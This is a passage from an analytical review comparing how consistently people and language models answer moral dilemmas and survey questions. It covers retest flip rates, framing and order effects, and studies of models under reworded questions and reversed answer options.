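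Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, point out that people often repeat their answer to a question even after answering another one in between, and that the conventional quantum model can't account for both this and order effects. Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, respond by using a more general kind of quantum measurement. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, instead test whether people really do repeat their answers.

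In one study, 325 people answered questions about 12 pairs of issues, including abortion, affirmative action and the use of military force. Each person rated one issue on a scale from 0 to 100, then rated a related issue, and then rated the original issue again, all in less than a minute. The changes between a person's first and second ratings of the same issue typically had a standard deviation of about 10 points. For a quarter of the participants it was below 3.5 points, and for another quarter it was above 15.

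Busemeyer and Wang count this as support for their model, but people who were careless with the slider would also have changed their ratings, and no comparison group rated an issue twice in a row. People were also asked what they thought "at this moment", now that they had considered the related issue, which invited change. For a comparison with language models, the amount of change matters more than its cause, and this is one of the few studies to measure how far individual people's opinions move within a minute.

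The 22% from the Clinton–Gore poll isn't a flip rate, because a person can trust Gore and distrust Clinton without being inconsistent. Kang has begun testing the same rule on a language model, but that test doesn't measure a flip rate either, since a respondent could obey the rule perfectly while changing its answers all the time.

### The order of the options and the habit of agreeing

The order of the answer options usually matters less than the order of the questions. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) analysed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys between 1995 and 2000. In each one, about half the respondents heard two options in one order and the rest heard them in reverse. On average, an option was 2.19 percentage points more popular when it came last.

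The average effect is small, but some experiments had larger ones. A typical experiment had 853 respondents, so a shift had to reach 6 or 7 points to be statistically significant. Responses shifted significantly towards the last option in 19.2% of the experiments, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance. They shifted significantly towards the first option in only 1.8%. The effect was larger when the questions were hard to follow, when each option was a complete sentence, and when people had already answered many other questions.

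These figures come from questions read aloud. When people read the options themselves, they tend to favour those near the top of the list, according to *Response order effects in the Youth Tobacco Survey*. Written surveys are a closer match for a language model that receives its questions as text. The topics differ too, since 250 of the 548 questions were about elections, candidates or the scandals around President Clinton, and only six were about the death penalty.

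People also tend to agree with statements whatever they are about, which is close to a bias towards answering "yes". *Question and Questionnaire Design* (Krosnick and Presser, 2009) puts the average size of this tendency at about 10 percentage points. This is a particular problem for surveys of values, which often consist of long lists of statements to agree or disagree with. If every statement favours the same side, a habit of agreeing will look like a firm and consistent conviction.

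### Asking again years later

The experiments described so far mostly compare groups, but political scientists have also asked the same people the same questions years apart. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) used interviews with a panel of Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 65% took the same side two years later, a retest flip rate of about 35%. If they had answered by tossing a coin, 50% would have taken the same side.

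Some of these people may have changed their minds, but if most had, their answers should have drifted further apart over four years than over two. Converse found no such drift on a question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. He concluded that a minority held fixed views and the rest were answering more or less at random. He thought many people have no real attitude to the issues that pollsters ask about.

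Christopher Achen replied in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that the inconsistency came mainly from the questions. Someone with a settled view may answer a vague question differently on different days. When Achen corrected for this noise statistically, he found that the attitudes behind the answers were very stable. He also found that well-informed people gave answers almost as noisy as everyone else's, which is hard to explain if the noise comes from people who know nothing about the issue.

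Both of these accounts can produce the same flip rate, so we can't use it to tell which is right. Suppose 30% of people never change their answer and the other 70% toss a coin each time. Half of the coin-tossers will change sides between two interviews, which gives a flip rate of 35%. If instead everyone leans towards one answer or the other and gives that answer about 77% of the time, the flip rate is also 35%.

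A third interview wouldn't help distinguish the two cases. Whenever three yes-or-no answers are not all the same, exactly two of the three pairs differ, so the flip rate determines how many people would give the same answer all three times, which is 47.5% in both cases. Even with four interviews, about 39% of people would be perfectly consistent in the first case and 36% in the second. Telling the cases apart would take many more repetitions, which is practical with a language model but not with people.

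John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered a third explanation in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). They argued that most people have conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones happen to come to mind when asked. A person might think of high taxes on one day and a sick neighbour on another, and so give different answers about public health insurance. Zaller and Feldman asked people what they had been thinking as they answered, and found that those with conflicting thoughts were more likely to change their answers later.

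This account also explains order effects. The question about American reporters in Russia makes people think of fairness just before they consider Communist reporters in America. The account also narrows the disagreement over whether people have "real" attitudes, since a person whose considerations mostly favour one side has a real leaning even though her answers vary.

Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder sided with Achen in *The Strength of Issues* (2008). They averaged people's answers to many questions on related issues and found that these averages were much more stable over time than the individual answers. We would expect this if the instability were mostly noise. For example, if single questions have a retest correlation of 0.4 and all measure the same underlying view, the average of ten of them should have a retest correlation of about 0.87.

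But the average of a person's answers can be stable even when the individual answers change. Someone may be reliably left of centre on economic policy and still have no stable view on the minimum wage. In *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (2019), Sean Freeder, Gabriel Lenz and Shad Turney used surveys from the United States and Britain, and found stable views mainly among people who knew which positions go together politically and who agreed with their own party. They estimated that on many policy issues, only 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views.

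Their finding seems to count against the idea that bad questions cause most of the instability, because a bad question should also make the answers of people who know a lot about politics unstable. It fits Zaller and Feldman's account better, because people who know where their party stands have one consideration that comes to mind every time. Their stable answers may therefore reflect party loyalty as much as careful thought about the issue.

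Shalom Schwartz's questionnaires measure how important people consider broad values such as security, tradition and benevolence. In one version, respondents read descriptions of different people and say how similar each one is to them. Researchers combine several answers into a score for each value and usually report that score's retest correlation, which should be higher than a single question's.

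A retest correlation implies a rough flip rate, the share of people who move from one side of the median to the other. If scores on both occasions follow a normal distribution, this share is arccos(r)/π, where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians. A correlation of 0.8, which most psychologists would consider good, means that about 20% of people change sides, and a correlation of 0.4 means that about 37% do. Many of them will have moved only slightly, because people near the median cross it easily.

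### Which of these figures can serve as a baseline

The wording and order experiments can't provide a human flip rate, since each person saw only one version. The shares do limit what it could be:

| Change | Share under each version | Net shift | Possible flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Forbid" or "not allow" speeches against democracy | 54% and 75% | 21 points | 21% to 71% |
| Communist reporters, asked first or second | 37% and 73% | 36 points | 36% to 90% |
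| "Allowed to speak" or "allowed the freedom to speak" | 65.8% and 71.7% | 5.9 points | 5.9% to 62.5% |
| Abortion for a woman who wants no more children, asked first or second | 61% and 48% | 13 points | 13% to 91% |
| Clinton's honesty, asked first or second | 50% and 57% | 7 points | 7% to 93% |

A model that reversed its answer on 40% of such questions would be within the possible human range for every row.

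The net shifts are still useful for comparing the direction and average size of a bias. A tester can ask a model many questions with the options in both orders and calculate the average shift towards the last option, as Holbrook and colleagues did for people. The comparison should use the average over all the questions because, on any one question, a single model will often shift more than a group of people, whose individual changes can cancel out.

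Converse's 35% is a true retest flip rate, but it covers two years, and some people will have changed their minds for good reasons in that time. It is best treated as a rough upper limit for single policy questions among Americans of that period. A model that reversed its answers to the same questions more than 35% of the time, with no change in wording, would be less consistent than those people were over two years. A lower rate would be much weaker evidence of how the model compares with people, because nobody knows how far below 35% the same people would have been after two weeks.

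Busemeyer and Wang's figure of about 10 points almost entirely avoids the problem of real change. To compare a model with people fairly, a tester would have to use the same scale and intervening question, keep the model's first rating in view, and invite it to reconsider. Otherwise the model would lack a reason that people had to change their ratings.

People also change their answers to questions that have little to do with values. In *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, participants decided in two separate sessions whether things belonged to categories such as tools, sports and fish. They changed 16% of their answers, counting changes to or from "unknown". So if people changed 15% or 20% of their answers to moral questions when asked again, that would not by itself show that their values are unusually unsteady. Opinion polls rarely ask the same people the same moral question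 twice within a week or two, but some experiments with moral dilemmas come closer to doing this.

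## How inconsistent people are in moral dilemmas

Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong gave people the same six moral dilemmas three times, with 6 to 8 days between sessions. In each dilemma, someone can save five people by causing the death of one. Participants, nearly all of them British, rated whether that person should do it on a scale from 1 (definitely should) to 7 (definitely should not), with 4 meaning "neither". The researchers changed the characters' names each time to make the stories harder to recognise.

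Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, reports how many people moved from one side of the midpoint to the other. These figures cover the 241 people who completed all three sessions and passed the attention checks:

| Dilemma | Reversed between first and second sessions | Reversed between second and third sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Making a noise that draws a shark towards a lone swimmer | 17% | 17% |
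| Diverting poisonous gas into a room with one worker | 20% | 16% |
| Pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a railway car | 11% | 7% |
| Killing a patient to give his organs to five others | 6% | 6% |
| Cutting a fellow hostage's throat so that the rest can escape | 17% | 15% |
| Smothering a crying baby so that soldiers don't find the group | 11% | 10% |

The average retest flip rate was 14% for the first interval and 12% for the second. These rates count people who moved onto or off the neutral midpoint as consistent, and about 11% of people made such a move in the first interval. Among people who took a side both times, the retest flip rate was about 16%.

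The average reversal was 3.56 points, more than half the length of the scale, and most were larger than a slip from 3 to 5. Reversals were spread widely across participants and didn't come from just a few careless people. Between the first two sessions, 46% of participants never reversed on any dilemma, compared with about 41% expected if everyone had been equally likely to reverse. Most people changed sides on at most two dilemmas.

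The rate also depends heavily on the dilemma. People reversed their judgments three times as often in the gas dilemma as in the organ dilemma, presumably because few of them were unsure about a surgeon killing a patient. A model that reversed 10% of the time would look more consistent than people in the gas dilemma and less consistent in the organ dilemma.

### Wavering or changing one's mind

People who had reversed once had five to eight times higher odds than others of reversing again, depending on the statistical model. Rehren takes this as evidence that the changes generally did not last. If some of these people had thought about the dilemmas during the week and reached a better answer, we would expect them to keep the new answer at the third session.

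With overall reversal rates of 14% and 12%, the higher odds of a second reversal imply that roughly 30% to 40% of people who had reversed once went back to their first answer, while about 8% of everyone else reversed. If people merely wavered around a fixed leaning on a yes-or-no question, half of those who had reversed would go back, because their third answer would be equally likely to match either of the first two. If every reversal were a lasting change of mind, almost nobody would go back. The estimate is closer to half than to zero, so most of the reversals look like wavering, though probably not all of them.

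Participants' own reports fit this. About 16% reported changing their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it. These participants accounted for only 19% of the reversals in the first interval. People who scored higher on a test of willingness to reconsider their beliefs were no more likely to reverse.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong calculated the correlation between ratings in the first two sessions for each of the six dilemmas, and the average was 0.66. Helzer and colleagues (2017) also found a correlation of 0.66 when they asked people for yes-or-no answers to five dilemmas and repeated the questions at least eight days later, but they correlated each person's average answer across the dilemmas. Averaging removes some of the noise, so their participants may have been less consistent on any one dilemma than 0.66 suggests.

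The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures broader moral commitments by having people rate statements, such as that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. Rehren compares two studies that gave people the questionnaire twice, about a month apart. Consistency differed between the studies. Among 123 students, the correlations between the first and second scores ranged from 0.68 for fairness to 0.82 for purity. Among 137 older people, they ranged from 0.46 for fairness to 0.75 for purity.

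Rehren also calculated reversals from a third study, in which 127 people answered the questionnaire three times over about three and a half years. Depending on the group of statements, between 13% and 20% of answers crossed the midpoint over the first two and a half years, and between 10% and 15% over the following year. He concludes that judgments about dilemmas are not unusually unstable, since people reversed them at similar rates. But people answered the dilemmas again after only a week. Either judgments about dilemmas are less stable than judgments about general statements, or most reversals are noise that appears whenever people are asked again, regardless of how much time has passed.

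### How far wording and order move people

People's answers flip 14% of the time when they are retested after a week, so framing effects have to be measured against that noise. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment described the same options either by their good results, such as lives saved, or by their bad results, such as lives lost. Petrinovich and O'Neill made this kind of change when they wrote "save" or "kill" in the trolley problem.

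In experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the average effect was half a standard deviation. If answers are split fairly evenly, that is a net shift of about 20 percentage points. Small studies with weak effects were missing from the published literature, probably because journals rarely accept them or researchers don't submit them. McDonald and colleagues estimated the results of 93 missing studies and added them to the analysis, which reduced the effect to 0.22 standard deviations, or a shift of about 9 points.

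Most of this evidence comes from the disease problem, in which 600 lives are at stake. Of the 243 effects that McDonald and colleagues compared by scenario, 116 came from the original version and 91 from variations on it. The reported averages imply an effect of only about 0.3 for the other 36, though this rough calculation doesn't correct for missing studies or account for differences in study size. The original 1981 experiment, in which rewording the options reduced the share of people choosing the certain one from 72% to 22%, is a poor guide to how much rewording usually changes moral judgments.

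The disease problem also may not measure moral judgment, since it asks which programme people favour. Demaree-Cotton therefore left it out of her review, along with Petrinovich and O'Neill's experiments, which asked what people would do. McDonald and colleagues included the disease problem because it involves harm to others, so a tester who wants a human baseline for questions about right and wrong should be cautious about using their average.

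The choice of moral term seems to matter less. *It's not right but it's permitted* describes and criticises a 2010 experiment by O'Hara and colleagues in which the term used in the question accounted for about 2% of the variation in answers.

The order of cases can have a large effect. Besides the 22-point shift in their experiment about a lie told to a car buyer, Haidt and Baron found that 80% of people judged a harmful act worse than a harmful omission when they read about the omission first, but only 50% did when they read about the act first. In both cases, people were more likely to judge the two versions alike when they started with the one that people tend to condemn more. Perhaps, after rating the first version harshly, they saw too little difference to rate the second more mildly.

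The order in which people read dilemmas doesn't affect every judgment, though. Lanteri and colleagues (2008) found that 94% of people considered it acceptable to turn the trolley when they read that dilemma first, compared with 78% when they had just considered pushing a man off the footbridge. But the share who accepted pushing him was nearly the same in both orders, at 46% and 48%. *Order effects in moral judgment* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2012) found the same asymmetry. The share who said the trolley should not be turned rose from 32% to 68% when people had first read less acceptable cases, while the share opposed to pushing the man only changed from 76% to 80%. Each group in that study had only about 25 people, so the size of the shift in the trolley case is uncertain.

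People in Rehren's study also changed their answers to the footbridge and transplant dilemmas least often when retested. People seem to answer most consistently, both over time and across different question orders, when an act strikes them as plainly wrong. Testers who choose dilemmas because they divide people will therefore tend to find humans at their least consistent.

### When the same people see both versions

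These framing and order experiments compared separate groups of people, except for a minority in the analysis by McDonald and colleagues. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested four types of moral framing by showing both versions to the same people, which most closely matches how testers usually examine models. They concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

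In another experiment of this kind, reported in *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. They gave the two cases different ratings in 62% of pairs. This figure includes small differences, such as 5 versus 6, as well as large ones, such as 1 versus 6. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest study, about 49% of ratings changed when people rated the same dilemma again a week later.

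The average size of the changes gives a better comparison. In the equivalent pairs, the two ratings differed by about 1.03 points on average, including pairs with no difference, or 21% of the length of the scale. For repeated dilemmas, the average difference was about 0.95 points on a longer scale, or 16% of its length. Much of the apparent inconsistency between equivalent cases might therefore appear even if people rated the same case again on a later date. The two studies used different people, dilemmas and intervals, so subtracting one figure from the other would not reliably show how much inconsistency is added by switching to an equivalent case.

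Participants in *Fallible but improvable* then had a chance to reconsider. Some saw the cases again one at a time, some saw both cases in a pair on the same screen, and others also saw their earlier answers and a question about whether those answers were consistent. The table shows what happened to pairs that had received different ratings:

| Second attempt | Pairs that became fully consistent | Average total difference across five pairs, before and after |
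|---|---|---|
| Cases shown separately | 38% | 5.11 and 3.68 points |
| Cases shown together | 52% | 5.10 and 2.98 points |
| Shown together, with a prompt about consistency | 51% | 5.26 and 2.82 points |

Some of the pairs that became consistent would have done so by chance, since they were selected for having differed the first time. But the total difference, which includes the pairs that were consistent at first, also fell in all three groups. Showing the cases together clearly helped, but the evidence that the prompt helped further was weak. Some people reduced an inconsistency without recognising it, while others openly admitted that their answers conflicted and still left them as they were.

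Seeing two cases together can also change which act people prefer. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly to save a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they judged each act separately, but as better when they judged the acts side by side.

This is only partly evidence of inconsistency, because seeing both acts gives people a relevant comparison. It is hard to judge how much a number of lives should count without another number beside it.

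Landy and colleagues also varied the task. In a matching task, people supply a value that would make two options equally good, and the researchers infer from it which option they prefer. In Landy (2023), 134 undergraduates did a matching task in one session and made choices or ratings in another, about two weeks apart. On average, they favoured the direct killing in 86% of cases when matching, but in only 53% when choosing or rating. Choices and ratings gave almost the same results as each other. Since the same students did both tasks, at least a third of their judgments must have differed between the two, far more than the roughly 14% of people who reversed when Rehren repeated a question unchanged. Landy and colleagues suggest that people sometimes construct a moral judgment on the spot to suit the task.

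### Whether people's judgments form a ranking

If people construct their judgments on the spot, they may have no stable ranking of acts from better to worse. A ranking has to be transitive, meaning that anyone who judges A better than B and B better than C should also judge A better than C. If they judge C better than A instead, their judgments form a circle, which a tester can detect by asking about all three pairs.

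But ordinary noise produces circles even in people who have a perfect ranking. Suppose that someone ranks A above B above C, and that her answer about any pair goes against her ranking with probability e. There are two ways for her answers to form a circle. Either only the answer about A and C is wrong, which has probability e(1 − e)², or the other two answers are both wrong and that one is right, which has probability e²(1 − e). The total is

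e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

Her retest flip rate on each pair is 2e(1 − e), exactly twice the rate of circles. With a retest flip rate of 14%, 7% of triples would be circles even though she had a firm ranking. A person who tossed a coin for every answer would produce circles in only 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers are circles.

So a person with circles in 10% of triples is not necessarily irrational, and one with circles in 20% is only slightly more consistent than someone choosing at random. The calculation is simplified, since real people are more likely to waver between options they consider nearly equal. But it still shows why researchers testing whether the moral choices of people or models form a ranking should ask about each pair more than once.

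### Whether philosophers are more consistent

Professional philosophers might be expected to do better, since they know these dilemmas well and spend their working lives looking for inconsistencies. In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared them with other academics and with people outside universities. Demaree-Cotton's review gives the share of each group who agreed with a judgment under each of two orders of presentation:

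| Judgment | Non-academics | Other academics | Philosophers | Philosophers with a PhD in ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act and omission are equally good or bad (oxygen dilemma) | 21% and 37% | 18% and 34% | 17% and 29% | 20% and 29% |
| Act and omission are equally good or bad (life-vest dilemma) | 44% and 33% | 42% and 23% | 38% and 25% | 38% and 17% |
| People who do the same thing should receive different punishments if chance leads to different outcomes | 20% and 20% | 18% and 18% | 29% and 45% | 38% and 38% |
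| Killing one person as a means to saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect | 46% and 53% | 51% and 55% | 62% and 46% | 59% and 40% |

On the first two judgments, which concern particular cases, philosophers shifted about as much as everyone else. On the last two, which concern general principles, philosophers shifted by 16 points each time, while neither comparison group shifted by more than 7. This may be because philosophers try harder to make their principles fit the cases they have just judged. If the order of the cases has already influenced those judgments, it will also influence a principle chosen to fit them.

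The figures for ethicists are less certain. Their 19-point shift on the last principle was not statistically significant, but it was the largest in that row, so the result doesn't show that they were unaffected. In a later experiment with the trolley and disease scenarios, Schwitzgebel and Cushman again found that expertise did not reduce framing or order effects. Making participants wait and reflect before answering did not reduce them either.

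These shifts show that philosophers are not perfectly consistent, so we can't use them as a standard of perfect consistency for judging models. But because these are net shifts, we can't tell from them whether a philosopher who answered the same dilemma twice would change sides less often than the 14% of ordinary people who did.

### Whether framing makes moral judgments unreliable

These results matter in philosophy partly because many philosophers rely on moral intuitions, which are moral beliefs that people hold without inferring them from other beliefs. According to moral intuitionism, some of these beliefs are justified without any supporting argument. Sinnott-Armstrong disagrees, arguing that an intuition needs independent support to be justified if we form it in circumstances that make it unreliable and we ought to know this. He says framing makes intuitions unreliable in many circumstances,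 and we ought to know that by now, so our intuitions in those circumstances need independent support.

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step but objects to the claim that any framing effect makes intuitions unreliable. She points out that we trust our eyesight without demanding that it be perfectly reliable. In her view, the reliability of an intuition depends on how likely the wording or order is to decide the answer. In the experiments she reviewed where framing had a significant effect, the net shifts averaged about 20 percentage points. She infers that about 80% of people would have given the same answer either way. Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of a belief too unreliable to be justified has a 45% chance of being false. She thinks 80% reliability is probably enough for a belief to be justified until we find a reason to doubt it.

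This again assumes that the frame shifts everyone who changes their answer in the same direction, but a study in her own table found opposite shifts in two groups. Tobia and colleagues (2013) asked whether a traveller is morally obliged to shoot one captive to save the others. Among non-philosophers, 19% said yes when the traveller was "you" and 53% when he was "Jim". Among philosophers, 36% said yes for "you" and 9% for "Jim".

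If a study had mixed the two groups in equal numbers, the overall shares would have been 27.5% and 31%. The net shift of 3.5 points would suggest that the wording didn't affect 96.5% of people, although the answers of at least 30% must have depended on it. Demaree-Cotton doubts that this case is a pure framing effect, because people know things about themselves that they don't know about Jim. She may be right, but the arithmetic would be the same for any wording that moves people in opposite directions. McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, object to her inference on similar grounds.

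In one respect, though, Demaree-Cotton's figure makes intuitions look less reliable than the evidence requires. Someone whose answer changes with the wording is wrong under at least one wording but may be right under the other. If both wordings are equally common, a flip rate of 20% implies that at least 10% of answers are wrong. Framing alone would have to flip 90% of judgments to guarantee an error rate of 45%. These error rates are minimums, since people who answer consistently may be consistently wrong, and no experiment on consistency can detect that.

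She also argues that most of these experiments use strange cases in which the right answer is hard to see, and that framing has less effect on strongly held views. The low flip rates for the transplant dilemma support her. Sinnott-Armstrong and his colleagues reply that some moral mistakes destroy friendships or lead to deaths, so even a small error rate may be too high. Both points seem reasonable. The dispute is now more about how much error we should accept before asking for an argument for a moral judgment than about how large framing effects are. The acceptable amount could differ between thought experiments and real decisions in a hospital.

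Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that even if framing rarely changes which answer people give, it may change how strongly they hold it, and philosophers often need to know which of two conflicting intuitions is stronger. The retest data give some reason to take this concern seriously, because about half of the 49% of ratings that changed within a week stayed on the same side of the midpoint, and a flip rate misses those changes.

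Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, suggests that framing effects may come from intuitions that are each stable but contradict one another, though everyone in this dispute treats the effects as a sign that judgments are unstable. The certain option seems right to him when it is described as saving 200 of 600 people, but the gamble seems right when the same option is described as letting 400 die. It also seems obvious to him that the right answer must be the same in both cases. He has all three intuitions at once, and they persist even though he knows they can't all be true, much as a visual illusion persists after we learn that it is an illusion.

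Knobe's account explains why some people in *Fallible but improvable* recognised a contradiction and left it unresolved. It doesn't explain why people reverse their answers when the wording stays the same, so it can't fully explain inconsistency in sacrificial dilemmas. A researcher could test how much it explains by giving people each version of a dilemma twice. If Knobe is right, they should usually repeat their answer to the same version and change it between versions, which would give a low retest flip rate and a high excess flip rate. If their judgments are simply unstable, they should change their answers about as often when the version stays the same as when it changes.

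## Giving models and people the same survey questions

In 2023, Peter Park, Philipp Schoenegger and Chongyang Zhu ran studies from Many Labs 2 on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from the generation behind the first ChatGPT. Many Labs 2 was a project in which laboratories around the world repeated well-known psychology experiments. People had given varied answers, but GPT-3.5 often gave the same answer in nearly every run, and some studies had too little variation to analyse. Its answer to a question about political views was conservative in 99.6% of runs, but liberal in 99.3% when the researchers listed the options in the opposite order.

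On that question, the model's answers differed about 1% of the time when the question was repeated in the same order and about 99% of the time between the two orders. A tester who only repeated the question would have concluded that GPT-3.5 had very firm political views. This was an extreme case, since most of the model's other uniform answers stayed the same when the order changed.

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models change their answers for the same reasons as people in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* They took questions from American opinion polls and altered them in five ways known to shift human answers, such as reversing the order of the options or wording a question to invite agreement. They also misspelled words, which earlier research had found does not change people's answers. Nine models answered 2,578 pairs of questions, answering each question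 50 times.

No model shifted the way people do on all five changes, and all nine models shifted significantly when words were misspelled. The Llama 2 chat models, which Meta had fine-tuned using people's ratings of their answers, were less affected than their base models by changes such as replacing "allow" with "forbid", but more affected by misspellings. Where both kinds of model shifted significantly, the effect was on average 81% larger in the chat models.

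Reacting to a misspelling seems like a clear fault, though some of the misspellings were severe. One version scrambled the middle of every longer word, turning "private citizens" into "pvarite citziens". Misspelling a word also changes the tokens a model receives, so the change is bigger for the model than for a reader who hardly notices it.

Some of the other pairs were not really the same question. In one, the first question is whether voting is a privilege that can be limited if citizens don't meet some requirements, and the second is whether it is a fundamental right that should not be forbidden in any way. Someone could reasonably say no to both. The human results also came from older studies with other questions, and Tjuatja and colleagues looked mainly at the direction of each shift. Their results show that models and people are inconsistent in different ways, but not which is more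 inconsistent.

### Eight thousand questions about values

Comparing the consistency of models and people requires asking both the same questions. Moore and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions on more than 300 topics, ranging from controversial ones such as euthanasia to uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. Paraphrases and translations into Chinese, German and Japanese brought the total to about 8,000 questions. The researchers read the 657 English paraphrases of the controversial questions themselves and removed only three for changing the meaning.

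GPT-4o and several open models answered the questions. Most of the open models had between 34 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The study excluded some smaller models that couldn't reliably answer multiple-choice questions. The human participants answered only the controversial American questions, in English. One group of 84 people answered several related questions on one topic, and another group of 81 answered paraphrases of the same question.

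For related questions, the inconsistency scores were as follows, on a scale that reaches about 0.46 when a respondent is certain of opposite answers:

| Respondent | Average | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3, base model | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

If the score works the way its maximum suggests, a person who gives one answer out of five that goes against the rest scores about 0.27, so the average participant was roughly that inconsistent. The figures for single topics are much less certain, because 84 people spread over 28 topics is only three per topic.

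Fine-tuned models and people also tended to be inconsistent about the same things. Both were inconsistent about euthanasia and religious freedom but consistent about women's rights and income inequality. The base models were about equally consistent on every topic. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones. We don't know whether the same is true of people, because they didn't answer the uncontroversial questions.

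The euthanasia questions help explain the high inconsistency scores on that topic. One is whether euthanasia is morally acceptable, and another is whether it could be misused if it were legal. Many thoughtful people would say yes to both, but Moore and colleagues count a yes to the first as support and a yes to the second as opposition, so those people look inconsistent. The women's rights questions are about things like equal pay and protection from discrimination, and a supporter can say yes to all of them without any tension between the answers.

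This affects people and models alike, so it doesn't spoil the comparison between them. But it means a high score for related questions isn't clearly a fault. Paraphrases are a better test, and Moore and colleagues report that large models were at least as consistent as their human participants on those too.

### Whether the models really did better

The scoring favored the models because it treated each person's answer as certain but used probabilities for the models' answers. If a model gives yes a probability of 0.6 under one paraphrase and 0.4 under another, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.029 bits. If a person with the same leanings answers yes to the first and no to the second, the divergence is 1 bit, about 34 times as much.

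On the scale that Moore and colleagues used, the difference is smaller but still large. The model would score about 0.07, and the person would score 0.46 if she gave opposite answers. With these leanings she would do that 52% of the time, so her average score would be about 0.24. The scoring method alone therefore adds 0.17 to her inconsistency score, more than the 0.10 gap between people and fine-tuned Llama 3 on related questions.

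This would have helped Llama 3 little if its probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, because scoring its plain answers would then have given nearly the same result. At least some of its probabilities were that extreme, since it scored 0.45 on its worst topic, which is only possible with nearly certain answers on both sides. Its advantage over people may therefore be partly real.

The base model's result is more doubtful. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.5 on every question would score zero and look more consistent than any human, even though answers sampled from it would be random. The Llama 3 base model's scores stayed between 0.07 and 0.20 on every topic. We would expect such scores if the question made little difference to its answers, but also if it had moderate, steady views. Scoring answers sampled from the model would show which explanation is right.

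On the other hand, people could remember their earlier answers, while the models saw each paraphrase separately. Nobody knows whether this offset the effect of the scoring. The results seem to be good evidence that the large models of 2024 were about as consistent as people on these questions, and weak evidence that they were more consistent.

### Rewording the question and reversing the options

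Paul Röttger and colleagues had come to a less favourable conclusion earlier in 2024. They tested models on the Political Compass, an online quiz that places people on left–right and libertarian–authoritarian scales. According to Moore and colleagues, Röttger's team found that a few models were fairly inconsistent across paraphrases and between multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

Moore and colleagues suggest that model size explains part of the disagreement, since earlier work had mostly found inconsistency in smaller models. But the question format also affects how consistent large models are. Most models became somewhat less consistent when the researchers asked for a paragraph of arguments and had Llama 3 judge which side it favoured. One Japanese model was 57% more consistent across a topic when it answered multiple-choice questions. People might also appear less consistent in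 essays than in multiple-choice surveys, but the study didn't ask its human participants to write essays.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025). They gave 17 models and 150 Americans three standard questionnaires, on sexism, racism and morality, in both the original wording and a reworded version. They counted how often a respondent chose exactly the same option both times. They used the models' written answers rather than probabilities, so they scored models and people the same way.

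Most models fell within the human range on all three questionnaires. The exceptions were on the racism questionnaire, where two small versions of Google's Gemma 3 fell below the range in all five runs, and two other models did so in some runs.

However, models could easily fall within that range. Jung and colleagues excluded a model only if its consistency would make it an outlier among people, more than 1.5 times the interquartile range below the lower quartile. If human consistency follows a normal distribution, only about 1 person in 300 is below that line, so a model could be less consistent than 99% of people and still pass.

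The participants also answered both versions in one session, with other questionnaires in between. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that memory could have affected the participants' answers. If it made them repeat their answers more often, the study overstated how consistent people are compared with the models.

Reversing the answer options had a much bigger effect on the models. When Jung and colleagues reversed scales such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer to only 28% of the items in the racism questionnaire, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 19% of those in the sexism questionnaire. Choosing at random from the six options in the sexism questionnaire would give the same answer 17% of the time.

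The 150 people never answered on the reversed scales. Jung and colleagues relied on earlier research, which found that reversing a scale makes little or no difference to people's answers, and took perfect consistency as the standard. That standard is too strict, because in the retest study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, about half of all ratings changed by at least a point within a week, even on the same scale. People answering twice in one sitting would presumably change fewer ratings, but surely some. Even so, it is hard to believe that people would do as badly as Qwen 2.5 7B.

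Changing the punctuation gives some idea of how much of this is noise. When Jung and colleagues replaced the colon after "Your answer" with a question mark, most models still gave the same answer at least 75% of the time. Some of the other answers would have changed even with the same punctuation, because the models ran at their default temperatures. For the worst models, reversing the scale lowered consistency much more than changing the punctuation did.

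Kang describes a test in which Rupprecht and colleagues gave 18 models questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, in 334,800 simulated interviews. They altered the questions in ten ways, and almost all the models tended to favour the last option. People who read a survey tend to favour the first options instead.

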